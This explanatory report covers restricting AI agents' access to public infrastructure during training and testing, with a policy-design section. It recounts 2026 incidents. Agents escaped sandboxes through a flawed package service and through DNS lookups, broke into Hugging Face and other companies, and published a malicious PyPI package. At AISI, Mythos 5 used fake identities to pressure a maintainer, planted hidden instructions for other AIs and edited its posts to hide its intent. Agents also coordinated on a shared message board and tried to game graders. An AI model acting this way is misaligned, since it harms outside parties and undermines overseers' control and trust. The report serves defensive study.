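# Restricting AI agents' access to public infrastructure during training and evaluation

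## How AI agents reach outside systems while they are trained and tested

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through tools, such as a web browser, a command line or an online service. Developers train and test agents by giving them tasks, many of which require something from someone else's computer, such as a software package, a search result or a page on a government site. Restricting access to public infrastructure means deciding which of those computers an agent may contact during training and testing, and enforcing that decision.

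Public infrastructure here means any system outside the developer's control that other people rely on. One example is the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public library of ready-made software used by programmers all over the world. An agent that overloads PyPI or tampers with it harms people who have no connection with the developer. Government portals, ordinary websites, code-hosting sites and the servers that translate web names into numerical addresses also count. These systems are part of the live internet, where an agent's requests reach other people's machines.

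In 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI has since stopped giving its most advanced models internet access during training, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

### Which stages let a model act

In pre-training, the first stage, developers gather a very large body of text, and the model learns to predict each next fragment from what came before. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, the newsletter issue *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Family, New Ways to Train Robots, Models Invoking Models* lists public web data, data licensed from partners, data from OpenAI's users and data supplied by human trainers. Software has to visit websites to collect the web data, but the model takes no part in that. It has no tools, and the training process uses its predictions only to correct it.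 Even after release, most language models only answer prompts, and *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) calls such deployments passive for that reason.

Many developers then train the model to imitate examples. In *OpenWebRL*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to use a browser, starting with 412 recorded sessions across 70 websites. The small model did not visit any websites at this stage, but the larger model had visited them to produce the recordings.

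In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model attempts tasks in a training environment, the software that supplies the task, the tools and the reward. A grading program scores each attempt, called a run, and the training software adjusts the model to make behaviour from high-scoring runs more likely. Nobody tells the model when to use each tool. Casey Chu, who worked on OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, says in The Decoder's *OpenAI’s new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality* that staff give the model its tools, "lock it in a room, and it experiments".

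A common method, group relative policy optimisation, has the model attempt the same task several times and compares each run with the others:

A_i = (R_i − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

R_i is the reward for run i, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over all runs of that task. A run with an above-average reward gets a positive A_i, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in that run. Yang and colleagues applied the same A_i to every turn of a run, so if an agent finds the right answer on a site it should not have visited and the grader misses this, the visit gets as much credit as the legitimate steps.

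An evaluation, a test of what a model can or will do, uses much the same setup as training but leaves the model unchanged. Terminal-Bench, a widely used set of 89 command-line tasks, has the usual parts. Each task includes a written instruction, a self-contained computing environment, a set of automatic checks and a worked solution, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026). Some evaluations remove protections on purpose. OpenAI wrote in its technical report on the Hugging Face incident that it ran its hacking tests without the filters that block dangerous cyber activity in its products, to measure the most a model could do.

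So an agent can act on the world during reinforcement learning and during evaluation, and in pre-training it cannot.

### A coding task

Developers normally run agents in a sandbox, a restricted computing environment meant to limit what a program can read, change and contact. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that carry out the actions a model chooses, such as editing a PowerPoint file.

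In the example below, an agent has to repair a bug. The outline follows *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), but the network steps are ones that a coding task can involve if the sandbox allows them.

1. The developer's software opens a sandbox with a copy of the faulty project in it, and the agent receives a written description of the bug.
2. The agent looks through the files and runs the program. It has two tools, one for running commands and one for editing text. Nothing has left the developer's machines so far.
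3. The program needs a library that is missing, so the agent issues an install command. The sandbox has only the registry's name and needs its numerical address, which means a name lookup. If the nearest name server lacks the answer, the query travels on to servers that other organisations run.
4. The sandbox contacts the registry and downloads the package.
5. The agent gets stuck and looks for help. It searches the web, or opens the project's page on a code-hosting site.
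6. The agent submits its repair, and the grading program runs the project's tests.

Requests can leave at steps 3, 4 and 5. The lookup is easy to overlook, since it can get out even where a filter would block the download that follows. In September 2026 an OpenAI model got outside through a misconfigured lookup service, according to a company statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026).

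Developers can remove some of these routes to outside systems in advance. *LEGO-RL* (2026), a system for training coding agents, packs everything the tests need into the sandbox, so grading does not depend on an outside network. OpenAI put an internal package service between its sandboxes and the public registries. The agent then connects to OpenAI's own server, but that server still has to fetch packages from outside, so an indirect route remains.

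Step 5 also makes cheating possible, because the published project may already contain the repair. To prevent cheating, *SWE-Chain* (2026), a test in which agents upgrade software packages, disables web search and package installation and blocks some code-hosting and registry sites. Protecting those sites is a side effect, and a test designer who cares only about cheating has no reason to block a site that holds no answers.

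### A web-research task

Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearcher*, trained an agent to answer factual questions with a live search engine. The agent reasons about the question, then sends a query to an outside search provider, which returns a title, an address and a short extract for each of about ten pages. The agent picks a page, and a separate reading agent fetches it, which requires another name lookup and a request to the site. The reading agent goes through the page in segments, noting what is relevant to the question and deciding after each segment whether to continue. The cycle repeats until the first agent gives an answer. The grading program then measures how much the answer's words overlap with those of a reference answer, and deducts a point if the format is wrong.

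Many web tasks require an agent to fill in forms. The agents that Yang and colleagues trained had 13 browser tools, including ones for clicking, typing and pressing keys. An agent needs these three to use the search box on a shopping site, but it could also use them to register an account, send a complaint to a ministry or place an order. The page determines what these actions do, so a developer cannot stop such an agent from submitting forms just by removing a tool.

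The volume of requests is far beyond what one person at a keyboard would produce. Zheng and colleagues had to handle bursts of up to 4,096 searches and page fetches at once, which they spread over 50 servers. Websites often responded with defences against automated visitors. The team also reduced outside requests by storing search results for reuse, for example for seven days. Yang and colleagues collected about 54,000 runs on live sites. Other systems are much larger. *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one that supports tens of thousands of sandboxes at a time, and The Decoder reports hundreds of thousands of virtual machines for ChatGPT agent. Even rare behaviour is likely to appear at this scale, since something an agent does once in 10,000 runs would occur about five times in 54,000.

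### Egress, allowlists and air gaps

Egress is network traffic that leaves the sandbox. The install command in the coding task produces egress, while opening a file already in the sandbox does not.

An allowlist lets an agent contact only the destinations listed. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a typical example. Its developers switched off the network where they could. For tasks that needed published packages or pre-trained models, they permitted PyPI, the Ubuntu and npm package collections and a few similar sources, and denied everything else by default. *SWE-Chain* instead uses a network-level blocklist, which forbids only the sites listed. If developers forget an entry, an allowlist breaks the task that needs it, while a blocklist lets the agent reach a site that should be forbidden.

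An air gap physically separates a computer from any outside network. The computer might sit in a locked room with no cable or wireless link, for example, with staff carrying data to it on a disk. People often ask for this when they say that developers should just unplug the models. It would be expensive. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that it would in effect mean moving research teams into the data centres. He also doubted that the safety gain would justify the burden for a company that did it alone. But a developer can block all outbound traffic from an agent without an air gap, by controlling the network in software while its engineers continue to work remotely. This is cheaper, but it depends on the software having no security flaws.

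### Reading, writing and access that nobody offered

What an agent does on an outside system matters as much as which system it reaches. An agent reads when it fetches what the owner offers to any visitor. It writes when it changes something on the owner's system, such as by posting a comment, uploading a file, submitting a form or creating an account. It gains unauthorized access when it gets past a barrier, for instance by using another person's password or exploiting a software flaw. On a package registry, downloading a library is reading and uploading a new version is writing. Uploading that version with a password that the library's maintainer accidentally leaked is unauthorized access, even if the password was publicly visible.

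Reading a web page always sends something out, if only the page's address, and thousands of simultaneous reads can burden a small site. Some site owners also use CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to keep programs out. For their main test results, Yang and colleagues used a commercial browser service that solves CAPTCHAs, because blocked pages would otherwise have counted as failures. The agent did only what its developers had arranged, but the site owners may not have offered access. A rule that simply permits "reading" does not settle whether their permission is needed.

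### Why developers allowed live access

Developers train agents on real websites partly so that they learn to search the web and operate sites with pop-ups, redirects and pages that change from one day to the next. In Yang and colleagues' work, average success on three live-web tests rose from 39.3% for the original model to 52.0% after imitation and 68.4% after reinforcement learning on live sites. Zheng and colleagues reported that agents trained on the real web scored up to 7.2 points higher than agents trained by reinforcement learning on fixed local collections of text, and concluded that real web environments are a fundamental requirement for robust research skills.

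The comparison does not fully support that conclusion. A fixed collection of text is a poor substitute for the web, so beating it does not show that a large, searchable copy of real pages would also fall short. Yang and colleagues also did not train a matching agent offline. Live training has drawbacks as well. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) calls it potentially expensive, slow and impossible to reproduce, and describes one system that uses a simulator for quick experiments and the real web only for the final training. OpenAI still says that connectivity is useful for teaching web skills, according to IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026), but the company now considers the live internet unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation".

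Agents also needed outside access to install software packages. Programs depend on particular versions of other programs, and nobody can predict every library an agent will need. Tests also had to resemble the work customers would give the agent, and a task written for an agent with internet access may not work without it. In May 2026, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task, which referred to files on Google Drive but ran in a sandbox with no internet access. The agent kept trying, and its attempts included an attack on the internal package service.

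An unnamed OpenAI security engineer quoted by InfoCom wrote that thousands of researchers build, alter and test these environments, which draw on many different resources. Each new task may need an exception, and somebody has to notice when an exception is too broad.

### What people assumed before

For years, the debate about confining AI concerned a hypothetical future system kept in a box, in contact with only a few careful humans. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the argument its authors used to make, that an AI that cannot affect the world is safe but useless, and that any channel that makes it useful also makes it dangerous. It also says that developers do not give AIs internet access during training, but do use computers connected to the internet to train them.

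Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in 2024 that models were not exposed to the internet during training. Others argued that this could not last, because a model that learns to query websites or call online services has to be connected to them while it learns. Outsiders had few ways to check this. One forum post, *how much do frontier llms code and browse while in training*, asked when the leading models were online during training and whether developers used offline copies of websites or "just hook up to a browser and let fly".

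Amodei's description fits pre-training well, but not the reinforcement learning on live search that Zheng and colleagues published in April 2025. The opposite view is also out of date, since OpenAI says it now teaches browsing on stored pages.

Anyone who wants to limit this traffic must decide what is off limits, and a list of sites will not be enough if an agent may read a government portal but must not file anything there. They must also decide how to enforce the limits, since instructing the agent, filtering its network traffic and physically disconnecting it are very different kinds of protection. Finally, they must decide who has to comply. The large developers are the obvious candidates, but outside testers run agents too, and *OpenWebRL*, which trained a browsing agent on live websites, came from researchers at a university and at Microsoft.

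## What happened when agents reached outside systems in 2026

Between April and September 2026, agents in training runs and tests repeatedly acted on other people's computers without permission. Some exploited a weakness to escape a closed sandbox. Others ran in sandboxes that staff had left open by mistake. Still others were deliberately given internet access and used it for things nobody had approved. Better isolation helps against escapes but makes no difference when testers have chosen to give an agent internet access, so each kind of failure needs a different limit.

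### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym. In each of the test's 898 tasks, an agent must write a working attack on a known software vulnerability. The agent proves success by retrieving a "flag", a piece of secret data on the target machine. The agents ran in sandboxes with no direct internet connection, but they were allowed to contact OpenAI's internal package service. That service had undiscovered security flaws, and according to OpenAI's technical report it became the agents' main route to the internet.

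Agents first got online on 8 July. The next day, an agent took full control of the virtual machine that contained its sandbox. When OpenAI's network controls blocked it from going online from there, it got past them by exploiting the package service. On 10 July, an agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and passed them to other agents. On 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset designed to make Hugging Face's servers disclose confidential files when they processed it.

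In under 13 hours, the agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face server to administrator-level access on several groups of servers. They ran code on 41 servers, copied four private code repositories, and took credentials for cloud accounts and the company's internal messaging. They also edited a private repository and proposed adding the change to Hugging Face's software, but it was never added. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, as Dubach notes in a blog post on the company's timeline. The company later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

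OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation from one another, but they all used the same package service. Some noticed traces of other agents there and began using it as a message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the best account of this. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents used the board, posting over 70,000 messages and files in five days, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent acted as an organiser and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all work assignments on the board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most apparently never used the board.

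Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, counts four victims besides Hugging Face, all unnamed services. In one case described in the technical report, agents used an exposed credential to store stolen passwords and attack code in a stranger's account with a storage provider. In another, an agent broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base for the attack. Modal's own platform was not compromised.

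### The warnings before July

Agents had been behaving like this for two months. On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach and left a note in the package service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and started writing their own. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the service to get internet access. Around that time, an OpenAI team saw both the notes and the forbidden access.

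In late June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the package service. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to the test, but those on call said there was no need to stop it. On 4 July, the agents' traffic brought the service down. OpenAI took it offline the next day, withdrew the agents' credentials, blocked the weaknesses it had found, and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. A day later, agents reached the internet again through a different flaw.

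Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts in hindsight that some of the signals could have led to an earlier response, but says its incident response leaders did not know how significant the messages were. By 5 July, however, its responders knew that agents had taken over the package service, and two days later OpenAI resumed testing with agents still able to use such a service. Repairing the known flaws was not enough because the agents could find new ones.

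A research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, played a smaller part. OpenAI had also trained the research model during the weeks when agents could use the message board and the route to the internet.

### Detection by the victim

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion before OpenAI did. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that it had contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent and had reported it to law enforcement, but it did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

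OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, eight days after agents had entered Hugging Face's production systems, but the alert was about agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored externally, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in response to the attack, and the companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July. If the agents had not also attacked OpenAI, or had not left the stolen credentials where staff could find them, the companies might have taken much longer to make the connection.

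### Reward hacking and impossible tasks

OpenAI's main explanation is reward hacking, meaning that the agents tried to pass the test by exploiting flaws in how it was set or marked instead of doing what it asked. OpenAI also blames impossible tasks, the model's persistence, and the influence of messages from other agents. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model has ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the board.

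The company traced the behaviour to training. After the incident, it reviewed millions of earlier runs, including the reasoning that models write before they act. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way into where the original was stored and copied it. The grader gave it a good score, and training made similar behaviour more likely. Another agent had to publish a post with a particular time. The site offered no way to set the time, so the agent gave itself administrator rights on the machine and changed the time directly. It also received a reward. In one of the training runs that produced the July model, this kind of probing became more frequent as training went on.

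Wijk and colleagues found that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring program worked, whereas OpenAI says that the agents were looking for solutions online. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flags. But they assumed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by cheating, so instead of simply submitting the flags, hundreds of agents looked for ways to fool the scorer or alter the transcripts. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never built such a check, and the agents could have cheated without accessing Hugging Face.

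Agents may have wanted both to find answers and to learn how their work would be marked, since they were asking for test material from Hugging Face on 8 July and most of the work on the scorer came later. A developer could reduce the temptation to look for answers by keeping them off the web, but that would not help with agents that want to know how their work will be marked.

In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the model attacked outside infrastructure less than 1% as often as before when it ran with the instructions and software of Codex, OpenAI's coding product.

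### The search agent that got out in September

In the second escape, an agent training to search the web had to find information about the author of a blog post using biographical clues. It was supposed to have only an offline web copy, a stored collection of pages used in place of the live internet. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reproduces much of OpenAI's account.

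On 20 September, the search tool returned irrelevant results, and the agent tried and failed to contact other search engines directly. It then guessed that its task came from BrowseComp, a public test of web research, found the test's questions in the offline copy, and looked for the answer there. When that also failed, it tested its network access. The web filter blocked a direct connection to a public chatbot, but the server that handled name lookups could still reach the internet. The agent used lookups to carry a message to the chatbot and got a reply. It then sent 18 more questions, of which 14 contained clues from the task and four were requests for ways to search the web or open a wider connection.

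An alert reached a human reviewer, but the run did not stop automatically, although OpenAI had expected it to. Staff were unsure whether it should have stopped, and they ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert. The agent did much less damage than the agents in July, since it used an outside chatbot and a public lookup service without breaking into anyone's systems. But two and a half hours is a long time for an agent that can act at machine speed. The agents in July took over large parts of a company's infrastructure in less than 13 hours.

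OpenAI said the cause was a gap in its network controls. Its safety case, the structured argument that the training was safe enough to go ahead, relied on the assumptions that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any successful attempt. The monitoring produced an alert, but nobody had made sure that an alert would end the run.

OpenAI's August report explained the July attack on Hugging Face by pointing to training that had rewarded agents for going out of bounds. That explanation is harder to apply to the September case, because the reward signal "already correctly penalised this behaviour" and the agent did it anyway. OpenAI abandoned that model's training and paused other work with its most capable models until it had tested the fix.

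### Connections left open by mistake

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests for agents that had got online. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had broken into real systems, which belonged to three organisations in total. All six took place in or around a testing environment built by Irregular, a company that creates and runs hacking tests for AI developers.

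The agents had to find a flag inside a fictional company's network. Anthropic told them in the instructions that everything was simulated and that they had no internet access. But the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, and nobody noticed. The agents could reach the internet without breaking out of their environment.

In the most damaging case, Irregular had invented a company whose name matched a real website's domain. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, had trouble reaching the simulated target and found the real company instead. The model broke in through basic weaknesses, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four runs, the model eventually identified the system as real in its written reasoning but carried on.

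A newer model, Claude Mythos 5, found setup instructions that told the fictional company's staff to install a package from PyPI, the public software library. No such package existed, so the model wrote a malicious package under that name and published it. To do this, it needed an account, an email address for the account, and apparently a phone number for the email address. It tried and failed to get money for a phone number, then found an email provider that did not ask for one. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. The model obtained the company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems.

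Early in that run, the model noted that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution." It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the year on the computers was 2026.

In the remaining case, an unreleased research model could not reach its target, scanned about 9,000 others, and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it identified the company as unrelated to the exercise.

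The earliest of these incidents happened in April, so at least twelve weeks passed before Anthropic found it. The company notified Irregular and tried to contact all three organisations on 27 July. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic had not reached the third when it published its findings on 30 July.

*Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a similar case. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July about a test in which an invented target name was also a real domain. The model had been told that it was offline, as Anthropic's models had. It exploited a basic weakness in the real website, then found credentials and used them to operate the site. Irregular had found no effects beyond the site's own data, though its audit was still under way. It also reported related incidents at other AI companies that had used the same environment.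 One mistake by a shared supplier can therefore affect several developers, who may not be able to detect it from their own records alone.

Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, because the models had false information about where they were. This explanation is convincing for the research model, which stopped, but less so for Opus 4.7, which kept attacking after it had recognised a real company. Anthropic also sees some sign that newer models behave better, but warns that three uncontrolled cases cannot establish this. Mythos 5 does not fit that pattern well, because it caused most of the problems in tests in Britain during the same week that Anthropic was reviewing its records.

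### Internet access given on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced AI models before and after companies release them. In late July, it was comparing two simulated computer networks that it uses to measure hacking ability. It ran seven models through 122 attempts, with the developers' cyber filters switched off. It also gave the models open internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 actions across 10 runs that went beyond the scope of the test.

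The agents had permission to use the internet, and AISI had assumed they would use it to fetch tools. No agent escaped, as Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* also points out.

In the worst sequence, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project on the code-sharing site GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also sent malicious files to real people and planted hidden instructions meant for other AI systems. Elsewhere it left public messages inviting other agents to cooperate, and some later agents found and used its old accounts.

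OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the 19 actions, both in one run. It used an access token that another company's agent had left in public, registered accounts with outside network providers, and put a server containing attack code on the public internet. The server did not work as intended, and OpenAI knows of no outside system that contacted it.

Of the 122 runs, 10 went out of bounds, nine with Mythos 5 and one with GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 had 43 attempts, so it went out of bounds in about one run in five, compared with one in 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests were difficult and the usual filters had been removed, so Mythos 5's rate is weak evidence of how often it would do this in ordinary use. But the rate is far too high to dismiss as a rare accident when repeating the same test.

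AISI's monitoring raised an alert on 28 July, when data left a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour, but the unwanted behaviour had begun up to three days before the alert. The alert came from general security monitoring that happened to detect Tor, so an agent using an ordinary connection might have gone on for longer. OpenAI says that AISI informed it on 3 August.

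AISI found no real-world harm, largely because people were careful. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public suspected a file was malicious and so opened it in a secure environment. AISI says several cases came close to causing harm.

AISI attributes the misbehavior partly to the difficulty of the task and to faulty instructions, which in some runs led the agent to conclude that the task could not be solved within the rules. But some agents misbehaved even with the correct instructions. These listed the networks that agents could attack and several systems that they could not, but did not specify what agents could do on the open internet. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and says that it was too slow to reconsider.

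This kind of misuse also happened outside hacking tests. OpenAI gave some of its training runs filtered access to the web. On 13 May, an agent with this access used someone's exposed Hugging Face token, a string that works like a password, to look for a file it needed. On 26 May, agents found six more exposed tokens, used them to create a repository on Hugging Face, and set up a small program there to relay web traffic. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity contributed to the July attack. A list of permitted websites would not have prevented the token misuse if it included Hugging Face, because the problem was what the agents did on the site.

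### What the published record leaves out

Apart from the Hugging Face case, these cases are known only because a developer or tester found its own agents' activity and decided to publish it. Anthropic started its search because OpenAI had disclosed its case publicly, and the victims Anthropic contacted had not noticed anything. There could easily be other cases that nobody has looked for. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm that analysed the incidents for company lawyers, notes that other organisations may lack AISI's ability to monitor agents and notify the people they affect.

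The searches were also uneven. Anthropic reviewed hacking tests, so its figure doesn't cover agents that were learning to fill in forms or do research on the web. Hacking tests may account for most of the recorded incidents partly because companies looked there first.

The frequency of this behaviour is hard to estimate because developers rarely publish the number of runs in which nothing went wrong, although AISI did. Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 come to about one in 23,500, but Anthropic does not say how many of the 141,006 took place on the misconfigured machines. If only a few hundred did, the rate among agents that were online would be far higher. For the July attack, the only available figure is a rough one of tens of thousands of agents, and OpenAI removed some other quantities from Wijk and colleagues' report to protect its intellectual property.

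Outside investigators have seen only part of the evidence. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and read about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators say their report notes any other removal that was important to their conclusions. They did not examine the earlier training incidents. OpenAI's claim that training reinforced the behaviour is plausible and goes against its own interest, but no outsider has confirmed it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR now wants independent investigators to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether a developer's planned remedies would work, which could take weeks or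 months.

It is also unclear how well the agents understood what they were doing. AISI has mixed evidence on whether its agents believed the people they tried to deceive were real. A clear instruction about the internet might stop an agent that is confused about where it is, but Opus 4.7's runs suggest that knowing where it is does not always stop an agent.

The delays below run from the agents' first known outside activity where the dates allow it.

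| Case | Type of failure | Detection delay | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, July | Escape through a flawed package service | OpenAI's first alert came 8 days after agents entered production systems; Hugging Face had already found the attack | Stolen credentials and private data, four copied code repositories, administrator-level access; other services also affected |
| OpenAI search agent, September | Escape through name lookups | Alert during the run; staff stopped it about 2.5 hours after acknowledging the alert | Unapproved use of an outside chatbot; no break-in |
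| Anthropic models in Irregular's tests, from April | Misconfiguration | At least 12 weeks for the earliest case | Three organisations broken into; malicious package ran on 15 systems |
| OpenAI model in Irregular's test | Misconfiguration | Date of the run not published; OpenAI learned of it on 29 July | One website broken into |
| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at AISI, July | Misuse of granted access | Up to 3 days, then about an hour to contain | No real-world harm found; failed attempts to deceive real people and get them to accept or run malicious code |

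## Writing the limits down: destinations, actions and exceptions

"The agent must not touch outside systems" is a sensible instruction, but software cannot check it because it doesn't specify whether loading a page counts as touching, whether the developer's own package service is an outside system, or what should happen when a task needs a library from PyPI. A machine-checkable policy defines these terms and cases in advance. Software can then compare each request with the written rules and allow it, refuse it or pass it to a person.

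That software has to run outside the agent. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent to an untrusted user of a shared computer, whose programs have to go through the operating system to open a file or a connection. The paper examines personal assistants that keep their security guidance in text files for the model to read. Only the model applies that guidance, so text the model reads later can override it.

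### Refusing or permitting by default

Every policy must specify how to handle requests that no rule mentions. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) argues that an agent's reach should be "off by default", with each task granting a narrow set of permissions that the developer can withdraw. OpenAI now takes this approach in training and blocks everything except "the resources the agent is authorized to use" (statement quoted by IANS).

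Commercial coding agents differ in their default internet access. GitHub puts its Copilot agent behind a firewall with a recommended allowlist, while Cursor gives its cloud agent internet access unless the customer restricts it. A permissive default is easier to justify when one engineer is watching one project than when an AI developer is running tens of thousands of sandboxes.

A default also has to cover mistakes in the policy itself. In *Agent tool governance*, GitLab, which hosts software projects, documents two defaults for its agents. If the service that reads the rules keeps failing, the agent gets no tools at all, but if nobody has written a rule for a tool, the agent may always use it. In training, a tool without a rule should be blocked, because people forget to write rules at least as easily as servers break down. Protection can also be missing altogether. According to GitLab's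 *Remote execution environment sandbox*, network isolation applies only when the agent runs in a compatible software image. A training policy should stop a run from starting if the checker is absent.

Refusing connections by default breaks tasks whose needs nobody foresaw. *Avalon-M1* sends all of its agents' outside traffic through a proxy server with two features that help. The proxy refuses connections immediately and gives the reason, so tools fail instead of hanging. It also has an audit mode, which logs what a policy would refuse without blocking it. Because nothing is blocked, it is safer to run a task's worked solution in this mode than a capable agent. The log then lists the hosts that the task needs.

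### Naming the destination

A rule can identify a destination by its numerical address, its domain name or the service it belongs to. Numerical addresses work well for network equipment but poorly for websites, because hosting companies often serve many unrelated sites from one address, and a site's address can change without notice. Domain names are more stable, but a single domain may hold material from millions of people. A rule that allows access to a code-hosting site for one library therefore also allows access to every other project on the site.

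A service, such as "Python packages", is a ready-made bundle of domains. Bundles save work but make it easy to allow more than intended. The default "Common dependencies" list in OpenAI's Codex contained 71 domains when the programmer Simon Willison looked at it.

The *Avalon-M1* developers wrote narrower rules that match both the host and the path, the part of a web address after the domain name. In their machine-learning tasks, agents could download models but not Hugging Face datasets. Some coding tasks used a public registry that also supplied later versions of the project the agent was repairing, and those versions contained the answer. The developers therefore put rules blocking that project and its copies before the rule allowing the registry.

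Even a precisely worded destination rule relies on the destination being secure. InfoQ (2026) warns that a compromised approved service can give access to everything the allowlist was meant to block. In July, OpenAI's package service gave such access and also served as a message board. The policy should therefore cover services inside the developer's network as well as outside ones. Engadget reports that OpenAI now also limits which agents may communicate with each other.

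### Kind and number of requests

Each web request has a method, which specifies the kind of request. GET retrieves a page, HEAD retrieves only information about it, and OPTIONS checks what the server supports. POST submits data, while PUT, PATCH and DELETE normally change or remove something on the server. OpenAI's Codex guide, *Agent internet access*, describes an option to permit only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS. This is an easy but inexact way to separate reading from writing, because many sites use POST for harmless searches and a badly built site may change data in response to a GET.

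Limits on volume are easy to get wrong, even though they are simple to write. A sample policy in *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) allows an agent 60 calls a minute. If a developer runs 4,096 agents at once, that limit permits 245,760 calls a minute, all of which could go to the same small website. To protect the site, the policy has to cap the total across all runs.

Limits on single actions also need to account for repetition. Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) describe *ceLLMate*, a system that restricts agents in a web browser. In their example, an agent allowed to buy a shopping cart worth less than $50 could buy two carts at $49 each. The system can therefore count matching requests and block any beyond a set number.

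### Credentials and exceptions

The policy should list every password, key or token that a run receives, and for most training tasks the list should be empty. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* proposes that a trusted authority issue an agent's permissions in a form that the checking software can verify. An agent would then gain no permission by finding a working password. The agents that used strangers' Hugging Face tokens in May would have broken such a rule.

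Some tasks will need more access than the standard policy allows, so someone must be able to grant exceptions. At GitLab, the owner of a group of projects sets rules for all of them, and the maintainers of each project can only keep or tighten those rules. GitLab's *Project-level Network Access Control for Remote Flows* adds that the list of permitted destinations is a file in the project, so changes to it must pass the same review as code changes. An AI developer could copy both ideas by letting whoever writes a training task tighten the company's policy but not loosen it, and having a reviewer with no stake in the task decide on exceptions. Written approvals would also help outside assessors. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls for assessors to examine which restrictions apply to a developer's internal agents and whether the agents can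 bypass them.

An exception should end on a fixed date, or sooner if the stage of work that needed it is over. Preparing a sandbox often requires wide network access to install software, but the agent does not need that access. Codex leaves the internet open to setup scripts but blocks it by default while the agent works, according to OpenAI's *智能体互联网访问*, the Chinese edition of the Codex guide. The *Avalon-M1* proxy switches to a stricter policy before the agent's first command and closes every connection opened under the old one.

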